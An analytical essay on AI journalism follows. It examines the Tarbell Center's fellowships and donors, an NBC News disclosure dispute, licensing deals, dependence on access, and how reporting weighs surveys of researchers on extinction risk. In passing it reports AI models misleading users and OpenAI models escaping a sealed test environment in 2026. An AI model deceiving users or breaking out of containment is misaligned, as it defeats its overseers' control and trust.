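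Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them, so editors choose their fellows from people Tarbell has approved.

Tarbell pays the fellows, so a host gets a reporter for little or nothing. *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) reports that fellows starting in 2027 will each receive $75,000 to $120,000, or $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. Talking Biz News gave a range of $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows in the previous class, so the top of that range has risen by half.

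The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Tarbell Center told donors in a 2025 appeal that it planned for 20 in 2026. In another appeal, it estimated that there were only "a few dozen" full-time AI reporters. If that was roughly right, 16 more made the beat noticeably larger. Not all fellows stay, though. By September 2025, 42% of those who had finished a full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets.

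Tarbell also gives grants for individual stories ($1,000 to $15,000 in 2025) and pays for residencies for senior writers. It publishes Transformer, a newsletter for people who make decisions about AI, directly rather than through an outside newsroom. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, the newsletter has some core views, its editors welcome debate on other questions, and its funders have no editorial role.

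In October 2026 Tarbell began funding whole newsrooms. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it would give away $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned a pilot of $500,000. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. The first two went to an NPR team that covers power and influence ($250,000) and to Roose and Newton's podcast, Machine Gods ($480,000). Tarbell began by supporting early-career reporters and now also supports Roose and Newton, two of the most prominent people on the beat.

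### Tarbell's own funders

Nearly all of Tarbell's recorded income comes from two sources. The table uses Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants. The entry recorded $25,993,457 in income up to autumn 2026.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
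| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |

The true total is probably a little higher, because the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several donors missing from the database, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation.

Coefficient Giving manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long been central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI an extinction risk. Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy when it recommended an early grant of $575,000 to support the fellowship. It placed the grant in its programme for building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so it was not only trying to rescue a struggling news industry.

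In its 2025 appeal to donors, Tarbell also described what it thought was wrong with AI journalism: shrinking newsrooms, neglected investigations, and journalists' scepticism that AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it on a large scale. It attributed the scepticism mainly to journalists not engaging with the evidence. That may be true of many reporters, but someone who had read the research and remained sceptical would reasonably see this explanation as taking a side.

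Some donors have also had a commercial interest. Moskovitz and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both invested early in Anthropic. Fellows cover Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, so a critic could suspect them of favoring one over the other. Tani found that fellows had written critically about both.

### The NBC News disclosure

The most specific complaint about Tarbell's funding concerns an October 2025 article by a Tarbell fellow at NBC News. The fellow reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

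OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, it objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. The company's representatives pointed out that Tarbell paid the fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, helped fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection to the article.

OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint. Crosson said it was "telling" that the company had tried to discredit the journalism without addressing its findings. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

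OpenAI was right that there was a conflict of interest. The institute had helped pay for the fellowship and was one of the injured parties in the story. Readers had good reason to want to know about the funding when deciding how much to sympathise with the institute. NBC should have told them from the start, and could also have given the story to a staff reporter.

The conflict does not show that the story was wrong or slanted. Whether a company has threatened a charity can be checked against the record, and Tani does not report that OpenAI asked NBC to correct any factual error. The institute made its donation in 2024, the year before the story, and nobody has produced evidence that the institute had any say in the assignment.

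The $150,000 is also only part of the connection. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, and by autumn 2026 his recorded gifts to Tarbell were 14 times as large as the institute's. A disclosure that named only the institute would omit his gifts, but one that traced every link among a few wealthy donors would be longer than some news stories.

### Choosing conclusions and choosing subjects

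Money can influence what a story concludes or which subjects a newspaper assigns reporters to cover. Suppose a foundation pays a newspaper to employ an AI reporter, who then receives the results of an ambiguous safety test. If the reporter exaggerates the results to please the foundation, the money has changed the story's conclusion and misinformed readers. If the reporter describes the results fairly, the grant may still have changed what the paper covers. Without it, the paper might have ignored the test and hired a housing reporter, in which case readers get more about AI and less about housing, even if every sentence is accurate.

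In late 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, alleged that donors sceptical of AI were paying to place reporters who would amplify the donors' concerns. It reviewed articles by that year's fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics.

The review is weak evidence about whether the funding shapes the fellows' conclusions. The reviewers published no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters. Most of their examples were immediate harms that reporters without grants also cover regularly, such as chatbots that encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres. Only one example, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is a typical concern of people who fear losing control of AI. The Examiner also acknowledged that fellows wrote some positive stories, such as one in the South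 China Morning Post about AI making a company's research more efficient.

The Examiner had a better argument about which subjects get covered. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. An editor who has to cut staff will find it easier to keep covering a subject if somebody else pays for the reporter. This is true even if every editor involved is independent, and donors may not be making the same offer for reporting on housing or local courts.

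Tarbell's defence mostly addresses whether its funding affects the conclusions journalists reach. Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and the centre's work and another between the centre and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Coefficient Giving says it plays no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to the outlets' own editors. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with the centre through Platformer.

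If these accounts are accurate, and there is no evidence that they aren't, nobody at Tarbell tells a fellow what to write. But a firewall can't remove the earlier influence of selection and training. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". It also believes that reporters who understood AI better would be less sceptical of its risks. An honest selector with that belief could favour worried applicants without meaning to.

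Tarbell openly influences which subjects its grant recipients cover. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the new fund's priorities, which include accountability reporting on leading AI companies, lobbying, AI incidents, China and the labour market. Recipients make all editorial decisions, but a newsroom that wants the money has an incentive to propose a project on the list. The list also includes AI's "transformative potential", so it covers more than AI's dangers.

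Semafor's Tani thought fellows had produced interesting work and scoops, and that OpenAI deserved close scrutiny. But with trust in the media so low, Tani suggested that editors "may want to think twice" about taking reporters paid by a group with an ideological position. Semafor itself took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement within weeks, without publishing any of the fellow's work.

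### Funders who dislike talk of extinction

Philanthropic money also supports the opposite view of what reporters should cover. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism worldwide, chose nine AI Accountability Fellows for 2026–27 and gives each up to $25,000 over ten months. They come from countries including Jordan, Malawi, Indonesia and Colombia, and will investigate data centres, surveillance and the models that governments use to make decisions.

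In its announcement *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Pulitzer Center accused large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It contrasted these narratives with AI's real and current effects, which it wants its fellows to cover. For the first time, each fellow must also carry out an "impact plan" to get their findings to affected communities and policymakers.

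The Examiner's argument would apply at least as strongly here. The Pulitzer Center has a declared position on which AI dangers matter, chooses journalists to investigate those dangers, and wants their work to lead to action. None of this shows that its fellows' stories are inaccurate, and the same is true of Tarbell's. The two programmes can support the same newsroom. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has hosted Tarbell fellows, and one of its reporters, Effie Webb, is in the new Pulitzer Center group.

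Two funders with opposing views might partly balance each other, but not if one has far more money. Nine grants of $25,000 come to $225,000, less than half of what Machine Gods alone will receive from Tarbell.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI also funds journalism. In September 2026 it committed another $10 million to an AI fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news and owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. Half is cash and half is credit for OpenAI's products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Microsoft shared the cost when the programme began in 2024, but OpenAI is paying for the new round alone.

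Tarbell pays reporters to write about AI, whereas Lenfest fellows help newsrooms use it. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, hired two engineers through the Lenfest programme to explore how AI could assist its reporting. Neither job involves covering OpenAI, so the money cannot directly influence a story about the company.

The funding could have an indirect effect. A newsroom that builds its tools with free credits may come to rely on the supplier, and its managers might then hesitate to offend it. Ben Werdmuller was ProPublica's senior director of technology when it joined the Lenfest AI Collaborative. In Werdmuller (2026), *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, he wrote that he never felt he had to abandon the newsroom's "extremely careful approach". His account is useful because he is not an AI enthusiast, but it covers how ProPublica adopted AI, not how it reported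 on AI companies.

In 2024 Microsoft sponsored Semafor's Signals, a news feed that journalists produced with the help of AI tools. Readers who want to know who paid the Tarbell fellow at NBC might reasonably want to know about this sponsorship when they read Semafor's assessment of Tarbell.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

The largest sums come from licensing deals, in which AI companies pay publishers for permission to use their articles to train models or answer users' questions. The Associated Press signed an early agreement with OpenAI in July 2023. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, followed in May 2024, and the Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is nearly ten times the total Tarbell has received since 2022, according to Manifund's records.

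These payments go to the publisher, not to individual reporters. An AI reporter at the Journal would earn the same salary whether a story pleased or angered OpenAI. But the paper's owners, who set its budget and outrank its editors, have a reason to want good relations with the company.

In May 2024, Vox published Piper's investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements. Twelve days later, Vox's parent company, Vox Media, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. The two companies were presumably negotiating when the story appeared, so Vox Media had an unusually strong motive to delay or soften it, but Vox published it anyway. One case can't rule out that other publishers have behaved differently, and outsiders can't examine stories that editors quietly drop.

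A deal with one AI company could also affect coverage of its competitors. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to help pay for Axios newsrooms in four more local markets. In November 2026 Axios published its disputed story about Anthropic employees and human control. There is no evidence that OpenAI was involved in that story, but anyone who distrusts the NBC article because of a $150,000 donation to Tarbell should, to be consistent, have doubts about the Axios story too.

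Lawsuits create the opposite incentive. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, so it could gain financially if courts and the public thought badly of them. Any hostility the suit caused did not immediately show in the paper's choice of sources. The articles Barakat studied, from the following three months, relied heavily on the technology industry. The Times also has a financial tie of the other kind, because it agreed in 2025 to license its work to Amazon.

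The Times's business side runs its lawsuits and licensing, while its editors decide what to publish. Its defence against a charge of bias is therefore the same as Tarbell's, that the people with a financial interest don't control the coverage. A reader who accepts this defence from the Times would need a specific reason to reject it from Tarbell. One possible reason is that Tarbell helps choose the reporters, while a company that buys a licence from the Times does not.

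### Dependence on access

Reporters can also depend on a company without receiving money from it. AI companies decide who gets early briefings, interviews with executives and a chance to try a model before its release. A specialist who annoys OpenAI risks more than a general reporter, who may not need to speak to the company again for a year. The specialist needs access every week, and losing it could mean missing stories that competitors have.

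Reporters who criticize an AI company can lose access to it. In 2020 Karen Hao, then at MIT Technology Review, published a critical profile of OpenAI after spending time in its offices. She has said that the company refused to speak to her for the next three years. She continued to report on OpenAI, and her 2025 book about the company, *Empire of AI*, drew on interviews with dozens of its current and former employees.

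A specialist who has built up such sources can keep reporting after losing official access, while a newcomer may not be able to. Both major scoops about conditions inside AI companies, Piper's in 2024 and the first Axios story in November 2026, came from documents or people the companies did not control. Access journalism probably has more influence on routine coverage of new products, for which the company is almost the only source.

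Access is also harder to disclose than money. NBC could describe Tarbell's funding in a sentence, but few articles explain that a company offered the interview, chose the executive and could withhold future interviews. Outlets could at least say when a company briefed them in advance and on what conditions.

### How to test the charge

Neither side in the dispute over Tarbell cites a systematic comparison of funded and unfunded AI reporting. The closest thing to one is a testimonial on Tarbell's fundraising page by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He wrote that fellows often asked better questions than their senior colleagues, had read the papers, and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with. He also recommended a $10,000 donation, which Tarbell later returned for an unrelated reason. He is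 still both a supporter of the programme and a source for its fellows, and he was relying on memory.

A better study of reporters' conclusions would compare how fellows and unfunded reporters covered the same events, using the same kind of blind coding needed to compare specialists with generalists. Fellows should exaggerate more often than unfunded reporters if Tarbell's money distorts conclusions, and make fewer mistakes in either direction if Hobbhahn is right.

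Even a clear difference would not show that the money caused it, because people already worried about AI may be more likely to apply. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place, and by including both groups' pre-application writing in the comparison. Tarbell could strengthen the test further by choosing at random among finalists it considered equally good.

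The main obstacle is the small number of fellows. A study needs about 63 reporters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which social scientists usually call medium-sized. If Tarbell met its target of 20 fellows for 2026, its classes from 2024 to 2026 total 43. With 43 reporters in each group, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a subtle bias would go undetected for several more years.

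Testing whether funding influences which subjects get covered requires a different comparison, between newsrooms. Applications for the first round of the $10 million fund close on December 11, 2026. If Tarbell shared the list of applicants, researchers could compare the AI coverage of successful and unsuccessful applicants for a year before and after the decision. They would need to count each newsroom's whole output, not only the funded stories, because an editor who gains an AI reporter may move an existing AI reporter to another beat. They should also record which subjects lost space.

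The same design would work for licensing deals, comparing publishers that signed, sued or did neither. It would have to start before the deals. Vicsek and colleagues found that the Wall Street Journal's AI articles were already more favourable than those of the New York Times and the Washington Post in 2021–22, about two years before News Corp signed with OpenAI. In a study that began in 2024, that existing difference could easily look like an effect of the money.

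## Does the press exaggerate catastrophic risk or understate it?

Some critics say reporters pass on company marketing or an organised panic, and others say they treat a grave danger as entertainment. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can show that the news is too alarming or not alarming enough. But we can check whether the people who issue warnings have something to sell, and whether readers get a fair idea of what AI researchers think. Marketing explains some executives' warnings but few other warnings. The typical researcher seems to take the risk of extinction more seriously than many sceptics suggest, but less seriously than the people who made headlines in September 2026.

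### Doom as advertising

The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, attacks the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation. He argues that talk of doom helps technology companies because it makes their software seem more capable than it is, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, and distances executives from their own bad decisions. He says it also draws attention away from less fantastic problems, such as regulators too weak to do their jobs. He thinks journalists go along with it because the story brings in readers without challenging anyone powerful.

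Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop the argument in *The AI Con* (2025). According to Scroll.in's summary, they argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse share the same faith in the technology, and that this faith leaves companies in control of its development. In 2023, Bender and Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute where Hanna works, responded to the open letter calling for a six-month pause by urging regulators to concentrate on what companies were already doing to people.

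For example, a company might announce that its next model may be too dangerous to release. Investors could conclude that the model is powerful. A legislative committee could invite the chief executive to discuss the risks AI might pose in 2030, and then have less time to ask about the teenagers the company's current chatbot has harmed.

Bode is right about part of September's coverage. Coxon revealed no secrets, yet by Bode's account the New York Times described his resignation as a whistleblower's "rebellion". Bode is less reliable on Coxon's beliefs, writing that his main concern was that software had "gone sentient". Coxon's thread was about self-improving superintelligence, which could be dangerous without being conscious. Bode also says the warnings came with no evidence, but acknowledges that recent hacks by AI agents prompted them.

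There is little sign that coverage of existential risk has crowded out coverage of immediate harms in the news as a whole. Content analyses found far more articles about immediate harms than about existential risk, and the headline experiments did not find that reading about extinction made people less worried about immediate harms. Neither kind of study covers autumn 2026, when the balance may have been different.

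### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Many warnings of catastrophe come from people who don't profit from AI, which suggests that the warnings aren't mainly advertising. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher and Turing Award winner, said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which advocates halting the race to build such systems. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for Time. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic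 researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has never worked for an AI company. An LPE Project article that mocks him as a "doom-monger" also notes that he supports a moratorium on building data centres, as do Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Supporting a moratorium is unlikely to be a way of promoting AI products, since the companies need data centres to make and run them.

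A defender of the marketing theory could answer that former employees may still own shares, as Coxon did in OpenAI, or that outsiders have absorbed the industry's inflated view of its products. The second point may be true of some outsiders, but they would be sincerely mistaken, so a reporter would have to show why they are wrong rather than point to what they gain.

Even executives' warnings can't all be explained as marketing for their products. *An International Agreement* also quotes Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman wrote this in early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, so he had no model to sell. But he soon had a company to staff, and the idea that careful people should be the first to build dangerous AI helped it recruit.

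Current employees are a harder case. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Companies don't normally advertise a product by asking for ways to slow it down. But the statement says that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and one signatory commented that AI would soon outdo the most capable humans by nearly any measure of intelligence. Bode would recognise these claims as a sales pitch. Asking for tools is also a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. The statement is good evidence that many employees are worried, but their worry could also be good for business.

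Researchers' open criticism of AI companies is harder to explain as marketing, because it makes their employers sound reckless, even if it might also make AI sound powerful. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* covered researchers who thought the companies were moving too fast. It reported that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

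### What a motive can tell us

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should persuade us, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An executive who benefits from alarm would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, the warning should raise the reader's estimate to

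0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 5.6%.

Suppose a scientist with nothing to gain would issue a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. A reader who thought the danger had about a 5% chance of being real should raise that estimate to about 14% after hearing the warning. These numbers are invented, but they help show why dismissing executives' warnings as marketing can go too far. An executive's motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than the reader already thought. The warning would lower the reader's estimate only if executives were less likely to warn about real dangers than about imaginary ones.

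The calculation applies only when we take someone's word for a claim. If a company publishes the records of a break-in and outsiders examine them, its motive for publishing hardly matters.

Motives are also hard to guess. In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader reports repeatedly finding that speculating about people's goals was a more misleading way to judge their forecasts than looking at their statements and track record. This is only one person's experience, but reporters can look up track records.

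### A campaign and a willing press

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues instead that an organised and well-funded movement produced the alarm and that the media amplified it. She lists an article called "Panic-as-a-Business is Expanding" among her work.

There is good evidence of such a campaign. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants aimed at getting elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. More recently, campaigners have turned to online video. The campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

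These figures are much weaker evidence about journalists, because paying video creators reaches the public without going through a newsroom. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, justified the payments by pointing to a "massive awareness gap with the public", which would be surprising if the press had been spreading panic for years. The other side has money too. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) mentions political action committees, backed by Silicon Valley, that want to minimise restrictions on the industry.

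The argument is strongest on sources. The Inquirer reports that the donors' money created a pipeline of people who found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A reporter could quote a company researcher, an academic and an official and think that three independent experts agree, when all three entered the field through the same few funders. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. This doesn't apply to sources such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who were famous for their work on neural networks long before they began to warn about extinction.

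Weiss-Blatt also asked prominent AI journalists why the panic was so much more extreme than the earlier backlash against social media. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, one journalist says people understand intuitively that AI could do far more than Facebook. Another says few transformative technologies seem to pose an existential risk. Both attribute the alarm to the technology rather than to a campaign. But if campaigners had influenced them, few reporters would admit it or even know.

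According to the newsletter directory Reletter, she reviewed ten studies of AI news in 2026 and complained that they miss organised creators and influencers. The criticism is fair because the content analyses count news articles, so someone who mostly watches YouTube may have seen far more about extinction than those studies suggest.

### Science fiction, feuds and races

AI safety researchers more often complain that people don't take the danger seriously enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that catastrophic scenarios deserve "serious attention rather than dismissal as science fiction" when knowledgeable people, including some who built AI systems, assign them a substantial probability. The Tarbell Center made a similar complaint about journalists in its appeal to donors.

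This complaint is most persuasive when it starts from researchers' own estimates of the risk. No regulator would license a nuclear reactor with a 10% chance of killing everyone in the nearest city. If the researchers who build AI think the chance of extinction is that high, then a story about which company has the best model, or which chief executive insulted another, leaves out the most important thing about AI. Describing AI development as a race also implies that somebody will win, and readers who see only that description may never ask whether anyone should be racing to build it.

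Older coverage often ignored catastrophic scenarios. The three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied hardly mentioned superintelligence. By September 2026, the mainstream press was covering these scenarios. Axios published Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) the day after Coxon resigned, and the Associated Press published *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) two weeks later. Between the two, Time ran Billy Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), a long report on the industry's alarm and the struggle to turn warnings into action.

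Stories about rivalry can also inform readers about the danger. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. If that is right, a reporter who explains why two companies can't trust each other to wait is covering a cause of the risk. Reporting on rivalry becomes a distraction when it covers only who is ahead.

The reactor comparison also has a weakness. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident from tested components and decades of operation, whereas the 10% figure is a person's judgement about something that has never happened. Newspapers have good reason to treat it with more caution, but they could still tell readers how many experts hold such a view.

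### What do AI researchers think?

The survey both sides argue about most is Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, questioned over 1,000 more in December 2024.

Three other surveys had different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey with an open question about what worried researchers. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports on a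 survey about the pace of development.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| *Prioritization of Risks*, late 2025 | Probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 from each of 24 risks, with business as usual | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |
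| University College London, via Intelligibberish | Researchers' worries, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
| Survey reported by Sandle, November 2026 | Views on the pace of frontier AI | More than half would slow or stop it |

The first result is the most useful benchmark for stories about extinction. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. IFLScience quoted the researchers who ran the survey as writing that "most people put some weight on both extremely good outcomes and extremely bad outcomes".

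The benchmark has serious limits. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, and they may have been unusually worried about AI or unusually interested in its future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Who answers can greatly affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of around 50% to an adapted version of the question among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk.

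Dietterich's objection was about framing. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That shows the answer doesn't depend on the exact wording. It doesn't show what researchers would say if nobody had raised extinction. The 3% is relevant to that question, but it measures something different from the 5%. A researcher might not mention extinction unprompted and still put its chance at 5% when asked directly.

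Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. The 2023 respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they did not expect a 50% chance of every occupation being automated until 2116. The two questions are similar enough that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents had not thought them through.

The Delphi study counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which one severe hurricane can cause. A headline saying that 18 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would therefore mislead readers if it left out the definition, since most people would picture mass death. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, but also inequality and unemployment.

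Journalists can misreport such surveys in either direction. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a short profile of the lead researcher, says AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but about 70% wanted it to have a higher priority than it had. *AI doomsday projections*, by contrast, says that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". That may be true, but readers would probably not guess that most of these experts could also put the chance of eventual extinction at 5% or more.

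### Is balance misleading?

Climate reporting is the usual example of how balanced coverage can mislead. For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain all of it. Most climate scientists had by then accepted the human contribution, so equal attention made a settled question look open.

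Both sides of the AI debate could use this finding. An AI safety campaigner might complain that every warning comes with an automatic rebuttal from a sceptic. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, makes the opposite complaint about a documentary, objecting that it puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom she calls the author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

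The comparison with climate science fails because AI researchers have no similar consensus. Climate scientists had decades of temperature records and physics that explained them, whereas AI researchers are predicting the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. Their estimates of the probability of extinction run from almost zero to near certainty. Weiss-Blatt's example also depends on whom the film-makers chose. If she had compared Bengio with a blogger who dismisses the risk, the more distinguished scientist would have been the one warning about it.

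Reporters can still create false balance on narrower questions that evidence can settle. Whether OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment in July 2026, for example, is a matter of record, and a story that gave equal space to someone who simply denied it would repeat the mistake the Boykoffs found.

Balanced reporting can also mislead because opinions differ so widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. A reporter who quoted him and then someone who considers the danger imaginary would cover both extremes but leave out the median researcher. A reporter also can't simply choose a point between two opposing views. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view of AI and that of the scenario "AI 2027". They expect AI to spread through the economy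 over decades, as electricity did, and they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Averaging the two forecasts would give a date that neither side believes.

### When the sceptics were wrong

The recent record suggests that sceptical stories can mislead readers as badly as credulous ones, though reporters often treat scepticism as the safe choice because it can't make them look gullible. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected whatever these leaders promised in six months to arrive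 in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a problem of that difficulty in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A journalist who quoted Marcus for balance that summer would have left readers worse informed.

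Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, and had long argued that AI would advance quickly, so he has reason to favour the conclusion. But he also criticises his own forecasts, including one that gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Forecasters did better in some other checks. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in one survey for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters predicted 40% and models scored 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and models scored 82%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 had got the pace of progress about right. When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of, their ranges were so narrow that at most half could turn out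 to be correct. These results don't justify assuming that AI always arrives early, even though it is not always overhyped.

Todd's findings weaken one part of the marketing charge. If executives were exaggerating what their products would soon do, their forecasts should have turned out far too high, but they were only a little too high. The same executives could still be wrong about extinction, because predicting what AI can do is different from judging how dangerous it is.

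Critics of doom make this mistake too. Two days after Coxon resigned, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) used Hinton's failed prediction that AI would replace radiologists to cast doubt on warnings of doom. Hinton misjudged how soon software would take over a job, which is a reason to distrust his dates but little evidence about whether people could control a system much more capable than they are.

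But the two kinds of error are connected. A simple way to estimate the risk by 2030 is to take the chance that AI becomes superhuman by then and multiply it by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Someone who put these at 20% and 10% in early 2025 would have estimated the risk at 2%. If the progress Todd describes persuaded them to raise the first number to 60%, their estimate would rise to 6%, even though they had learned nothing about whether such systems are dangerous. Evidence about the second number has to come from other sources, such as the break-ins of 2026 or tests of how well safeguards work. Greater capability could even lower the second number, if AI turned out to be good at finding flaws in other AI systems.

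### Proportionate coverage

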